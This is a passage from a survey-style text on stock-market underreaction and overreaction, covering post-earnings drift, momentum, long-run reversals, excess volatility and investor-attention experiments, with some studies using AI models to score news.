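Because of the joint-hypothesis problem, the drift could also be compensation for risk. But the returns that Bernard and Thomas found are hard to explain this way, because the risk would have to be concentrated in the few days around later reports and then change sign a year after the surprise. Fink and colleagues add that studies of real stocks find that exposure to market risk changes too little around announcements to account for the drift. Prices also drifted in a market they designed so that traders as a group faced no risk.

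Ball and Brown remained reluctant to call the drift a market error. *Ball and Brown (1968) After Five Decades* (2019) presents a replication covering the United States from 1971 to 2017 and 16 other countries. The textbook chapter quotes them as arguing, also in 2019, that the drift's persistence is evidence against market inefficiency. Presumably they meant that traders would have eliminated a simple mistake by competing to profit from it. The argument is weaker now that the drift has faded in larger stocks, as one would expect if it had been a mistake.

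Trading costs can explain why the drift lasted so long after traders knew about it. Chordia, Goyal and colleagues, in *Liquidity and Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift*, found that buying stocks with good earnings surprises and selling those with bad ones earned 0.04% a month in the most liquid stocks, which are the easiest to trade, and 2.43% a month in the least liquid. By their estimates, trading costs would have taken up 70 to 100% of the strategy's paper profits.

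Trading costs might produce drift even if investors are rational. *Why Has PEAD Declined Over Time?* (Kettell, McInnis and Zhao, 2022) uses the usual abbreviation for the drift and describes an argument by Ng and colleagues that informed investors stop trading once the remaining profit is smaller than the cost of trading. If a share worth $41 trades at $40, and buying and later selling it costs $1.50, nobody gains by correcting the price. This helps explain why a gap remains, but is less helpful in explaining why the gap closes over the next two months.

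### The decline of the drift

Martineau examined about 312,000 announcements between 1984 and 2019. He separated microcaps from larger companies. Microcaps are companies small enough to rank in the smallest fifth of the New York Stock Exchange, and they make up about 60% of US stocks but only 3% of the market's value. The table gives the average rise in abnormal return, in percentage points, for each one-decile increase in analyst surprise.

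| Period | Larger stocks, first two days | Larger stocks, days 2 to 60 | Microcaps, first two days | Microcaps, days 2 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1990 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2001–2005 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2006–2010 | 1.2 | −0.1 (not significant) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 2016–2019 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 (not significant) |

In the 1980s, more than half of the price response to earnings surprises in larger stocks came after the announcement. This drift was 0.3 points per decile of surprise, or about 2.7 points between the top and bottom deciles. Since 2006, the whole response has been immediate, and in 2016–2019 a little of it later reversed, which suggests slight overreaction. Microcap prices continued to drift after announcements until about 2015. *Measuring What is Repeated and Novel in Earnings Disclosures Using Optimal Transport* (2026) likewise finds that the earnings surprise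 no longer predicts returns over the following 60 days.

The usual explanation is faster and cheaper trading. Martineau points out that high-frequency trading firms now supply most of the prices at which others can buy and sell, and that these firms change their quotes in response to the news itself, without waiting for trades to move prices. But speed alone can't explain why the first-day figure for larger stocks rose from 0.2 to 1.2. If prices had merely absorbed the same information sooner, it would have risen only to about 0.5. Martineau checked whether less information now leaks before the announcement and found that this did not explain the increase.

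Kettell and colleagues propose that earnings news has become less persistent. Each quarter, they take the companies with the best and worst surprises and measure the gap between the two groups' average ranks in the next quarter. That gap has shrunk since the 1970s, and controlling for the change cuts the downward trend in drift by more than half and leaves the trend statistically insignificant. The decline in drift is also concentrated late in the quarter, when news about the next earnings tends to arrive. If this explanation is right, investors may misread earnings as badly as ever, but the error costs them less because one quarter's earnings are now less useful for predicting the next quarter's.

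The theory fits the timing of the decline well, but it doesn't explain the stronger first reaction, since less persistent earnings should matter less to a company's value. Kettell and colleagues accept that faster trading and less persistent earnings may both have contributed. They also find that drift in the first few days has grown stronger, which seems to contradict Martineau. Small companies may account for some of the difference. Kettell and colleagues mainly measure surprises against the year-earlier quarter so that they can include companies that no analyst follows. With that measure, Martineau also finds some drift, but only in microcaps and for no more than five days.

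The same issue divides more recent studies. UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Post-Earnings Announcement Drift a Thing?* describes two papers, accepted for publication in 2025, that found that the drift still exists. It also describes a reply to them by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, *Keeping it Simple* (2025). One of the papers, by Dickerson, Julliard and Mueller, used a ready-made earnings strategy. Subrahmanyam rebuilt that strategy with data from 2001 to 2024 and got a t-statistic of 2.18, just above the usual significance threshold of 2. Without microcaps, it fell to 1.43. The other paper, by Hirshleifer, Peng and Wang, reported a t-statistic of around 14, but its sample also included microcaps.

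Subrahmanyam's result makes the first paper poor evidence of drift in the stocks that make up most of the market, although a value of 1.43 doesn't show that those stocks have no drift. The strategy also sorts companies by how their share prices reacted to earnings, not by the earnings surprise, so it tests the slightly different question of whether large price reactions continue.

### Drift after the words of an earnings call

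Companies usually discuss their results with analysts in a conference call soon after publishing them. In *PEAD.txt*, Meursault, Liang and colleagues (2023) measured the surprise in the words of these calls. For each quarter, they fitted a statistical model to the previous two years of calls, using the most common words and two-word phrases to predict whether the share's one-day abnormal return would be high, flat or low. They then applied the model to new calls, counting a call as good news if it contained many phrases that had previously accompanied high returns.

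Between 2010 and 2019, companies whose earnings calls scored highest on a text model beat those with the lowest scores by 2.87% over the next 63 trading days and by 8.01% over a year. Sorting the same sample by the earnings figure gave gaps of 1.54% and 4.63%. Both kinds of drift shrank in the second half of the period, but the text-based drift shrank less. The model was trained on first-day returns, so it picked out phrases that investors had already noticed in earlier calls. The later drift suggests that investors noticed the news but gave it too little weight.

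Words seem to take longer than numbers to affect prices. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Numbers, Slow Language*, studied 5,428 announcements from 2022 to 2025. By the next market open, the numerical surprise had lost nearly all its power to predict returns, while the tone of the earnings call, as scored by a language model, predicted returns best during the next trading day. They followed prices only to the end of that day, so their results can't confirm a drift lasting months.

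Investors can underreact to a type of information in some circumstances and overreact to it in others. *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns* (2026) examines how often managers use passive language. After a disappointing earnings figure, investors underreacted to such language. They did not respond to it on the day, and a one-standard-deviation increase in it predicted a return of −0.41% over the following weeks. After a good figure, they overreacted, marking the shares down for it immediately, and the shares then recovered by 0.20%.

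### Price moves with and without news

Chan (2003) studied company headlines in general, not just earnings news. According to the summary in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), stocks drifted in the direction of the news after price moves that came with a headline and reversed after large moves that came without one, mostly among small and illiquid stocks. One interpretation is that investors underreact to news and overreact to price changes themselves.

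The reversals may have a simpler explanation. A fund that needs cash may have to sell a large holding quickly, at a discount that attracts buyers. When the price recovers, the buyers earn a return for supplying the cash, even if nobody misjudged the company's value. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* attributes this view of reversals to Nagel, who found them larger when markets were more volatile. This view can't explain the drift after headlines, so the drift is better evidence of misreaction.

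In *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026) used language models to label 4.57 million articles about roughly 3,000 US stocks, published between 2023 and 2026, by subject and by whether the news was good, bad or neutral. Between 6 and 20 trading days after publication, shares fell by 0.62% following good news and by 0.63% following bad news. These declines initially suggested that investors had overreacted to good news and underreacted to bad news.

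Both patterns arose because most stocks in the sample did worse than the benchmark in this period, whether or not they were in the news. When the researchers subtracted the average return after neutral news, both effects fell to almost zero. Tone also added nothing to the returns of a trading strategy. Betting against the tone of news about small companies' product launches and partnerships earned 15.8% a year before costs, while betting against every small company in the news earned 15.9%.

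Differences between news subjects remained after this correction. Over the same 15 trading days, shares moved a further 0.35% in the direction of the news after dividends and other payouts, and 0.22% after earnings. They moved back by 0.34% after commentary linking a stock to the wider economy, and by 0.18% after product launches. Kargarzadeh and colleagues conclude that markets underreact to numbers and overreact to stories. This fits Griffin and Tversky's distinction between the strength and weight of evidence, since a launch can be a striking story but give little reliable information about profits.

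The results for payouts, earnings and economic commentary remain significant after a correction for testing 17 subjects at once, but the result for launches is borderline. The launch effect also disappears when the researchers compare launches only with neutral articles about launches. The earnings drift halves to 0.11% when they count only the first report of each story. This drift is also hard to compare with Martineau's null result, because Kargarzadeh and colleagues sort events by the tone of the articles rather than the size of the surprise.

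### A pre-registered test on S&P 500 news

Some of the same researchers then ran a stricter test, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the returns. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) had AI models read news about S&P 500 companies, with the names removed, at 9:15 each morning, 15 minutes before the market opened. The models predicted how each share would perform once investors had absorbed the news. The test ran from January to July 2026 and covered 13,748 cases in which a company had important news before the open.

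Three commercial models ranked companies by predicted performance, and these rankings had a correlation of about 0.075 with the companies' ranking by price change between the previous close and the open. The correlation with the change after the open was about zero, so the news was already in the price when the market opened. The overnight correlation doesn't show that the models could have predicted the overnight change, because early trading starts at 4:00 a.m. and part of the move had already happened when they received the news.

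The commercial models also correctly identified the company in the news from four candidates between 62% and 74% of the time, compared with 28% for a guess based only on how much news each company usually gets. Memory of past events could therefore have helped them, but an open model that barely recognized the companies showed the same difference between overnight and daytime returns. The model the researchers trained themselves, on which the main hypotheses depended, had little predictive power in either period.

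After the close, the models read the day's news again, and the researchers compared each share's move with the move that the model's reading implied. One commercial model identified 5,021 underreactions this way. In these cases, the share had on average moved in the opposite direction to the news. Twenty trading days later, it was still about one typical daily move from its starting price in that opposite direction, whereas the model's reading implied a move of 0.38 typical daily moves in the direction of the news. Shares that the model classed as overreacting gave back part of their move, which shrank from 3.16 typical daily moves to 2.82, but the main regression found no significant reversal.

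These results fit Martineau's finding that drift has disappeared in larger stocks, but they are weaker evidence against underreaction than they first appear. When a share falls on news that looks good, investors may know something that the articles left out. The cases where the price and the model disagree most will also include many of the model's mistakes, along with any mistakes by the market. The kind of news may also matter. In a descriptive comparison, prices had moved 78% of the way to the model's estimate after 20 days for numerical news, and not at all toward it for narrative news. None of the trading strategies the researchers specified in advance survived trading costs and a correction for the number of strategies tried.

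## Stock momentum and long-run reversals

Event studies start from a dated piece of news, but researchers can also sort shares by their past returns alone. US shares that beat others over the past 3 to 12 months have tended to keep beating them for up to a year, a pattern called momentum. Shares that beat others over 3 to 5 years have tended to fall behind afterwards. Momentum looks like underreaction to news, while the long-run reversal looks like overreaction. But the joint-hypothesis problem is more serious over several years than in studies of a few days.

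### Reversals after three to five years

De Bondt and Thaler (1985), in *Does the Stock Market Overreact?*, reasoned that if share prices overshoot, extreme moves should reverse, with the most extreme reversing most. They took monthly returns on New York Stock Exchange shares from 1926 to 1982 and subtracted the market's average return for each month. At the end of every third year from 1932 to 1977, they added up each share's excess returns over the previous 36 months. They put the 35 shares with the highest totals in a winner portfolio and the 35 with the lowest in a loser portfolio, then followed both for the next 36 months. This gave them 16 separate tests.

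On average, the losers beat the market by 19.6% over the three years and the winners trailed it by 5.0%, a gap of 24.6 percentage points. After the first twelve months the gap was 5.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. When De Bondt and Thaler sorted shares by one year of past returns instead of three, they found no reversal.

January returns account for 20.7 points of the 24.6-point gap, with 10.5 in the first January, 4.9 in the second and 5.3 in the third. A common explanation for high January returns is that investors sell losing shares in December to claim the loss against tax, and prices rebound once the selling stops. De Bondt and Thaler doubted that this fully explained the pattern. In a longer test, the losers rebounded in five Januaries in a row, by much more than they had fallen at the end of the year. But overreaction doesn't explain the timing either, since investors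 have no obvious reason to correct their mistakes in January.

Some of the losers' gains may not have been real. Dealers buy shares at the bid price and sell them at the slightly higher ask price. If the bid is $1.00 and the ask is $1.10, a share whose last trade of the month alternates between the two appears to rise by 10% one month and fall by 9.1% the next. Adding these returns gives a gain of 0.9% that no investor earned, and De Bondt and Thaler added monthly returns this way. The bias is largest for very low-priced shares, which are common among past losers.

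Jegadeesh and Titman (1999), in *Profitability of Momentum Strategies*, cite work by Conrad and Kaul that traced much of De Bondt and Thaler's reversal to low-priced shares. When Jegadeesh and Titman sorted shares into portfolios by six months of returns, losers beat winners by 6.5% in the average January between 1965 and 1989. The gap fell to 2.9% when they excluded shares priced below $5.

The losers could also have earned more because they were riskier. De Bondt and Thaler did not think so, because the losers' average beta, which measures how far a share tends to move when the market moves by 1%, was 1.03, compared with 1.37 for the winners. But they estimated beta from the five years before the sort. When a company's share price collapses, its debt becomes larger relative to the value of its shares, so the shares usually become more sensitive to the market.

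Even after adjusting for beta and company size, Chopra, Lakonishok and Ritter found in *Measuring Abnormal Performance* that the worst-performing stocks of the previous five years beat the best by 5 to 10% a year over the next five. The effect was much stronger among small companies. The losers also beat the winners in the few days around quarterly earnings reports, which is harder to attribute to risk.

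### Momentum over six to twelve months

Many fund managers in the 1980s bought shares that had recently risen, even though De Bondt and Thaler's results seemed to support buying shares that had fallen. Jegadeesh and Titman (1993), in *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers*, suspected that the managers and the results differed because they involved different time horizons. For each month from 1965 to 1989, they ranked shares on the New York and American exchanges by returns over the previous six months. Their main strategy was to buy the top tenth, sell the bottom tenth short and hold both positions for six months.

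The winners earned 1.74% a month and the losers 0.79%, a difference of 0.95 points before trading costs. Jegadeesh and Titman tried 32 versions of the strategy, with different ranking and holding periods and with or without a week's gap between them, and all of them made money. The losers had higher betas than the winners, so exposure to the market could not explain the profits. January was again an exception, with the main strategy losing about 7% on average, compared with an average gain of 1.66% a month from February to December.

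Even a pattern this strong can be a fluke if enough people have searched for one. Jegadeesh and Titman calculated that the best of 100 independent strategies with no real merit would look at least this good about 10% of the time, and the best of 650 about half the time. They therefore tested the strategy on data from 1990 to 1997, which did not exist when they designed it. Without shares priced below $5, it earned 1.01% a month, compared with 1.11% in the original period. This is good evidence that the original result was not just a chance pattern found by searching through many.

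Momentum can also lose a lot of money quickly, usually when the market rebounds after a fall. The losers then tend to be companies whose shares are especially sensitive to the market, and an investor who has sold them short loses heavily if they recover. In July 1932 an index of US shares rose 43% after falling 40% over the previous six months, and Jegadeesh and Titman calculate that the main strategy would have lost 40% that month. In August the index rose another 66% and the strategy would have lost another 68%. Part of momentum's average profit may therefore be compensation for the risk of a crash, which an average beta from calmer years would not reflect.

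Momentum strategies crashed again in 2009, when shares recovered from the financial crisis. According to LeCompte's *Momentum Overview from the Discoverers*, a 2011 review by Jegadeesh and Titman found that a momentum strategy gained an average of 13.5% a year before costs between 1990 and 2009, but lost 36.5% in 2009.

Momentum may have weakened. CFA Institute's *Has Momentum Lost Its Momentum?* (2017) summarizes a study in which US momentum profits were statistically insignificant between 1999 and 2012. The researchers found that extreme volatility in those years was not responsible. They also found no 14-year period between 1965 and 1998 in which the strategy had failed to make a profit. One of their explanations is that traders who had learned of the pattern began to react more strongly to winners and losers during the ranking period, which left less profit for later.

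An insignificant result over 14 years is weaker evidence than it sounds. Jegadeesh and Titman's original profit had a t-statistic of 3.07 over 25 years. With the same average profit and variability, the t-statistic over 14 years would be about 2.3, so a moderate decline in profit would make the result insignificant. The data also end in 2012, before the latest decline in earnings drift, so they are a poor guide to how strong momentum is now.

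### What happens to the same shares later

In the 1965–1989 data, the main momentum strategy's cumulative profit reached 9.5% after twelve months and then fell to about 4% by the end of the third year, though the fall was estimated too imprecisely to rule out chance. Winners also had higher returns than losers around earnings reports for the first seven months after the sort, but lower returns for the following 13 months. Investors seem to have been too cautious about the winners at first and too hopeful later.

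Jegadeesh and Titman later followed the portfolios for five years, using data up to 1997. The average cumulative profit fell from 11% after one year to 0.8% after five. This rules out Conrad and Kaul's proposal that winners are simply companies with permanently higher expected returns. If they were, the profit would have kept growing by about 1% a month and reached roughly 60% by the end of the fifth year.

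Two different mistakes could produce a rise followed by a reversal. Suppose good news makes a $100 share worth $120. In one case, the price first rises to $110, continues to $130 as buyers chase the rise, and then settles at $120. Investors have underreacted and then overreacted. In the other case, the price goes straight to $120, the correct value, before buyers push it to $130 and it falls back to $120. This is delayed overreaction, because the first response was right and the excess came later. A researcher who sorts shares after the first rise sees momentum and then reversal in both cases, but the final price is above the price at the time of the sort only in the first case.

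By this reasoning, the five-year average points to delayed overreaction, because almost none of the profit lasted. But the average combines two very different periods:

| Years | Cumulative profit after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1981 | 11.3% | 5.5% | −5.8% |
| 1982–1997 | 10.7% | 11.7% | 7.6% |

In the earlier period, the losers ended up ahead of the winners, which suggests that prices had already moved too far before stocks were sorted into the two groups. In the later period, most of the profit lasted, which suggests mainly underreaction. Momentum was about equally strong in both periods, so a theory that momentum always ends in reversal has trouble explaining the later one. These results are portfolio averages, so the shares that kept rising may not be the ones that later fell.

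Differences in the kinds of company in each portfolio explain part of the reversal. The losers' returns moved more closely with those of small companies and of value companies, whose share prices are low relative to the book value of their assets. Both kinds of company earned unusually high returns in the earlier period. The Fama-French three-factor model adjusts for exposure to the market, small companies and value companies. After this adjustment, the reversal was significant only in the fourth and fifth years. The extra return on small companies averaged about 0.5% a month before the early 1980s and slightly less than zero afterwards, which helps explain why the reversal weakened.

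The same adjustment made first-year momentum slightly stronger, because the winners had less exposure than the losers to all three factors. Momentum is therefore more reliable than the long-run reversal. Several behavioural models predict both patterns, but the published version of the study, Jegadeesh and Titman (2001), *Profitability of Momentum Strategies*, concludes that the support it finds for these models "should be tempered with caution".

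### Analysts' growth forecasts

Adjusting for small and value companies does not settle whether investors made mistakes. Value shares may earn more because they are riskier, or because investors were too pessimistic about them. Survey data can help separate the two explanations because they record what some people expected beforehand. La Porta (1996), in *Expectations and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, used stock analysts' forecasts and found that expectations of earnings growth were too extreme.

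Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*, repeated La Porta's test with 20 more years of data. Every December from 1981 to 2015, they sorted US companies into ten groups by analysts' forecasts of annual earnings growth over the next three to five years. The average forecast was 4% in the lowest group and 38% in the highest. Over the following year, shares in the lowest group returned 15% and those in the highest returned 3%. La Porta had found a larger gap, about 20 percentage points, for 1982 to 1991.

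The highest forecasts went to companies that had grown quickly. Among companies that started with positive earnings, those in the top group had raised their earnings per share by 56% over the previous three years. Growth slowed in the three years after the sort. The top group's average earnings per share rose from 0.16 to 0.21, or by about a third, whereas growth of 38% a year would have multiplied them by 2.6. Analysts cut their forecasts as the disappointing results arrived. When analysts had raised their long-term growth forecasts, actual growth also tended to fall short of them, so the error-on-revision coefficient was negative. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that analysts reacted about twice as strongly to news as they should have, although they also found some underreaction at shorter horizons.

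Analysts may issue optimistic forecasts to please the companies they cover, so investors may not share their errors. But returns around earnings reports suggest that investors also expected the fast growth to continue. Shares in the top group did well around the reports before the sort and poorly around those after it.

Analysts were too optimistic even about the lowest group, though less so than about the favourites. The model of overreaction that Bordalo and colleagues propose does not predict this. It better explains why the favourites disappointed than why the least favoured companies did well.

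Risk does not easily explain the top group's lower returns, because it earned less despite having a higher beta and doing worse when the market fell. The gap remained after adjusting for the three Fama–French factors, but it became insignificant when the researchers also adjusted for profitability or for the tendency of low-beta shares to do well. They argue that mistaken expectations could still explain the gap, since a factor can predict returns because investors misjudge a whole class of companies. *Finance without exotic risk* (2024) supports this argument. It uses analysts' growth expectations to calculate what companies' returns would have been if changes in expectations had driven them, and finds that these calculated returns account for much of the difference in returns that economists usually attribute to risk factors. If so, prices could have been wrong even if size and value factors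 explain the long-run reversal.

### Excess volatility

Overreaction should also make prices too volatile. In 1981 Robert Shiller tested this for the US stock market as a whole. If a price is the best forecast of what a share's future dividends will turn out to be worth today, then

value of later dividends = price + forecast error,

and the error must be unrelated to the price. The variance of the left side is therefore the variance of the price plus the variance of the error, so prices should vary less than the values they forecast. If a share will turn out to be worth $80 or $120 with equal probability, for example, investors who know nothing more will keep its price at $100. Investors who learn the answer will move it to $80 or $120, but never beyond that range.

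Shiller found that over about a century, stock prices had varied far more than later dividends could justify. The weakness of his test is that it assumed a constant discount rate, the return investors use to convert future dividends into today's money. A share that will pay $5 a year forever is worth $100 if investors require a 5% return, but only about $71 if they require 7%. Prices can therefore swing widely without any change in expected dividends. Fama replied that volatility tests show that expected returns vary, but not whether the variation is rational.

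In *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices*, Augenblick and Lazarus (2023) avoid most of this problem by comparing the prices of options that expire on the same day. Suppose one option pays $1 if the S&P 500 ends flat and another pays $1 if it ends 5% higher. A general change in discount rates moves both prices by the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. They convert this ratio into a probability that the market will end flat rather than 5% higher, then apply the movement test to that probability.

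The probabilities implied by option prices may still be distorted, because investors may value an extra dollar more when the market has done badly. The option that pays in the worse outcome then costs more than its probability alone would justify. Let φ be the ratio of a dollar's value in the worse outcome to its value in the better one. If φ is 9 and investors think the two outcomes equally likely, the prices imply a 90% chance of the worse one. If the implied chance then falls to 10%, the investors' real estimate must have fallen from 50% to about 1%. A rational investor would rarely swing back and forth between those beliefs, so large swings in the implied probability are suspicious even when φ is unknown.

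Augenblick and Lazarus turn this into a limit. Let p\* be the implied probability at the start and p the real probability behind it. If φ is constant, average movement can exceed starting uncertainty by at most

p\* × (p\* − p).

With p\* at 50% and φ at 3, p is 25%, so the upper limit on average movement is 0.375 instead of 0.25. Even if φ were infinite, p would be zero and the limit would be 0.5.

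They found that movement routinely exceeded the limits in S&P 500 options data from 1996 to 2018, even after they corrected for noise in the recorded prices. Meeting the looser limit generally required implausibly large values of φ. In many cases, no value of φ met a stricter limit, which they derived with further assumptions about how news arrives.

Rapid week-to-week changes in φ don't seem to explain the excess movement in a way that is consistent with rational prices. In simulations, even large rational changes in φ added very little movement, because a rational investor's estimate of what a dollar will be worth to her can't keep changing widely either. Excess movement was also strongly related to measures of overreaction, but not to measures of how much the price of risk was changing. Together, these results make a considerably stronger case for overreaction than Shiller's test alone.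 Augenblick and Lazarus (2025) conclude in a later version, *Excess Movement in Option-Implied Beliefs*, that the S&P 500 index itself is too volatile.

The index can move too much even when individual shares show momentum. Momentum depends on how companies perform relative to one another, and an index averages out most of those differences. Investors can overreact to news about the whole economy while reacting too slowly to news about a single company.

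## Natural experiments on investor attention

If a share keeps rising after good news, investors may have misjudged the news, or many may not have noticed it at first. Researchers can rarely tell which from returns alone, so they look for natural experiments, in which ordinary events change how much attention investors pay to news while its content stays the same, or nearly so.

### The EntreMed case

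On Sunday, May 3, 1998, The New York Times ran a front-page story about two drugs that had made tumours disappear in mice. Shares in EntreMed, the small biotechnology company developing them, had ended the previous week at about $12. On Monday they reached $85 before closing at $51.81. According to CNNfn's *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (1998), the 330% rise added $509 million to the company's market value, even though experts cautioned that the drugs might not work in people.

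The findings in the New York Times' May 1998 article on EntreMed were already public. The company's shares had risen 28%, to $15.25, on November 28, 1997, when Nature published results for one of its cancer drugs. In the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*, EntreMed's chief financial officer says the May article made more people aware of the research but contained no new scientific findings. Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev, who analysed the case in a 2001 paper, point out that newspapers, including the New York Times, had covered the research more than five months earlier.

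Time's *Why Biotech Stocks Are Cheap* reports that the shares ended the week at $33.25, after changing hands an average of four times each. They had lost almost half of Monday's gain, so Monday's price looks like an overreaction. But they were still worth nearly three times as much as before the article, and they closed above $30 in the next three weeks too. Investors may have been too inattentive in November, making part of the rise a late correction, or the excitement may have lasted. One company's share price can't show which explanation is right, and prominent coverage may also have some real value to a company that needs to raise money.

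The case suggests that people underreact to news they overlook and overreact to salient news, which stands out because it is vivid, prominent or repeated. Studies with larger samples have tested both ideas.

### Busy days and Fridays

In *Driven to Distraction*, Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2009) asked whether other companies' earnings reports distract investors. The median day in their sample had 71 earnings announcements, while the busiest tenth of days each had at least about 290. In *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, DellaVigna and Pollet (2009) compared Friday announcements with those on other weekdays, on the theory that the coming weekend distracts investors.

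Both studies measured how much shares with the best earnings surprises outperformed those with the worst, first over two days and then over roughly the next three months. The table gives comparisons without controls for differences between companies, taken from the 2007 version of Hirshleifer and colleagues' study and the 2008 version of DellaVigna and Pollet's.

| Day of the announcement | First reaction | Later drift | Sum |
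|---|---|---|---|
| Few other announcements | 7.07% | 2.81% | 9.9% |
| Many other announcements | 5.67% | 7.41% | 13.1% |
| Monday to Thursday | 6.59% | 5.14% | 11.7% |
| Friday | 5.71% | 9.76% | 15.5% |

When companies reported earnings on Fridays or on days with many other announcements, prices moved less at first and drifted more later. Less informative earnings would not easily explain this, because both the initial move and the later drift should then be smaller. Trading volume was also lower in both cases. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that reports from unrelated industries distracted investors more than reports from the same industry. This fits an explanation based on attention, because one film company's results may help an investor value another film company, while an oil company's results only take up the investor's time.

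DellaVigna and Pollet's model shows how inattention produces this pattern. Some investors see the earnings report and trade on it, while the others trade as if there had been no report. If the news justifies a $10 rise, the price might rise by $6 at first and by the other $4 once everyone has the information. The share of investors who were distracted must be at least as large as the delayed share of the price response, because those who miss the report face more uncertainty, trade more cautiously and so have less influence on the price. DellaVigna and Pollet estimate that 60% of the response to Friday news came late, compared with 40% on other days, so in their model at least those shares of investors were distracted.

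Attention doesn't explain everything in the table. If distraction only delayed the response, the first reaction and later drift would add up to the same total on busy and quiet days. On busy days the first reaction was 1.4 points smaller, but the later drift was 4.6 points larger. Some of the excess may be chance, because returns over three months are noisy and the drift did not increase steadily from quiet days to busy ones. The companies with news on busy days may also have differed from those with news on quiet days. When Hirshleifer and colleagues controlled for company size, analyst coverage, the day of the week and several other factors, the first reaction was still about 20% weaker on the busiest days than on the quietest.

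Most of the extra drift after Friday announcements appeared more than 30 trading days later, which is odd if investors were distracted only by the weekend. DellaVigna and Pollet suggest that investors don't realise they have missed something until other news makes them look at the company again.

The busy-day data end in 2004 and the Friday data in 2006, when the drift after earnings reports was larger than it is now. The spread of automated trading may also have reduced distraction since then. *Are algorithmic traders distracted?*, a study of the Indian stock market, finds that extraneous news distracts human traders more than algorithms, especially in companies with many individual shareholders. The size of the effect in the older US data is therefore a poor guide to how much distraction affects the market today.

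### The dispute over Fridays

Companies choose when to report, and in DellaVigna and Pollet's sample only 5.7% of announcements came on a Friday. The companies that reported on Fridays were about 10% smaller than the rest and had worse earnings surprises. Managers who want to support today's share price have a reason to release bad news when fewer people are watching, as DellaVigna and Pollet's model predicts. A comparison of Fridays with other days may therefore be a comparison of different kinds of company.

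Suppose a surprise of a given size moves the shares of most companies by 6%, but moves the shares of companies that sometimes report on Fridays by only 4%, whichever day they report. The average reaction will be 4% on Fridays and close to 6% on other days, even if investors are equally attentive all week.

Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday announcements special?*, found this pattern in US announcements of earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share repurchases and new share issues. According to Vedrashko's summary (2016), companies that had made at least one Friday announcement got weaker reactions than companies that had made none, even to announcements made from Monday to Thursday. Among the companies that had made Friday announcements, the reaction was no weaker on Fridays than on other days.

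DellaVigna and Pollet had partly anticipated this objection. They repeated their tests on companies that made between 10% and 90% of their announcements on Fridays. The gap in first reactions shrank, as Michaely and colleagues would expect, but the extra drift grew. Selection therefore explains the weak first reaction better than it explains the later drift.

Later work has not fully resolved the question. In *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021) write that, after correction, the US Friday effect disappears for every kind of announcement except earnings, but Michaely and colleagues describe their own result differently. Chapple and colleagues found no Friday effect in Australia, where companies have to disclose important news continuously. In a companion paper, *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news*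 (2016), Michaely and colleagues found that the worst earnings news comes out on Friday evenings and is followed by the largest drift and by insider trading in the direction of the news. So Friday evening may still be special, but partly because of what managers choose to release then.

Direct measures of attention support the busy-day result more than the Friday one. *Don't File on Friday* (Simmons, 2014) describes a working paper by Ed deHaan and co-authors that found no fall in attention to earnings on Fridays. It did find less attention on busy days and after trading hours, when managers also report more bad news. This supports the idea that busy days distract investors, but it also means that companies may choose busy days for the same reason some choose Friday evenings.

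### Front-page placement on the Bloomberg terminal

A better experiment would take the choice away from companies. Fedyk (2024), in *Front‐Page News*, used articles on the Bloomberg terminal, the news and data service that many professional traders keep open all day. Some articles appear prominently on its front page, while others of similar importance do not. In the paper's 2017 version, Fedyk reports that neither an algorithm nor active finance professionals could tell the two groups apart.

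In the first ten minutes, front-page articles were followed by 3.4 times as much trading as the others, and by price moves, up or down, that were 2.8 times as large. Prices fully absorbed front-page news within an hour. The reaction to the other articles eventually caught up, but took much longer.

This is the strongest evidence here that inattention itself causes underreaction, because the two groups of articles differ mainly in where readers see them. It also shows that prominence need not cause overreaction. After front-page news, prices kept moving in the same direction for 30 to 45 minutes, when they should have reversed if they had initially moved too far. Prices that had reacted to less prominent news later converged with them. Professional traders reacted faster to real news simply because it had a better position on the screen. In the EntreMed case, the news was old and many of its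 new readers were members of the public.

### News about a customer

Investors can also notice news about one company and miss what it means for another. On June 8, 2001, the golf-equipment company Callaway cut its forecast of quarterly revenue from $300 million to $250 million. By that day's close, its shares had fallen 30% in two days. Lower sales at Callaway meant fewer orders for its supplier Coastcast, but Coastcast's shares reacted slowly. Cohen and Frazzini (2008) use this case in *Economic Links and Predictable Returns* to introduce a wider pattern. They bought suppliers whose main customers had recently received good news and sold short suppliers whose main customers had received bad news. This strategy earned over 1.5% a month after adjustment for risk.

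The information was public, since companies disclose their largest customers. In Cohen and Frazzini's sample, each customer accounted for an average of 20% of its supplier's sales. If such a customer cuts its orders by a quarter, the supplier loses 5% of its sales and probably a larger share of its profit.

Ali and Hirshleifer (2017), in *Shared Analyst Coverage*, found that the slow spread of news between customers and suppliers is part of a larger pattern among companies that the same stock analysts follow. They used the returns of these linked companies to predict a company's own return, and a trading strategy based on this earned 1.68% a month. After they controlled for it, a strategy based on customers' returns no longer earned a significant return. Analysts were also slow to adjust their forecasts to news about linked companies, and the effects were stronger where the links were complex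 or indirect.

The analysts' slowness suggests that mistaken expectations play a part, since a forecast includes no compensation for risk. But the customer studies isolate the effect of attention less cleanly than Fedyk's. A supplier differs from its customer in size and trading costs as well as in how obviously the news concerns it, and working out how the news affects a supplier takes skill as well as attention.

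### Stale and recombined news

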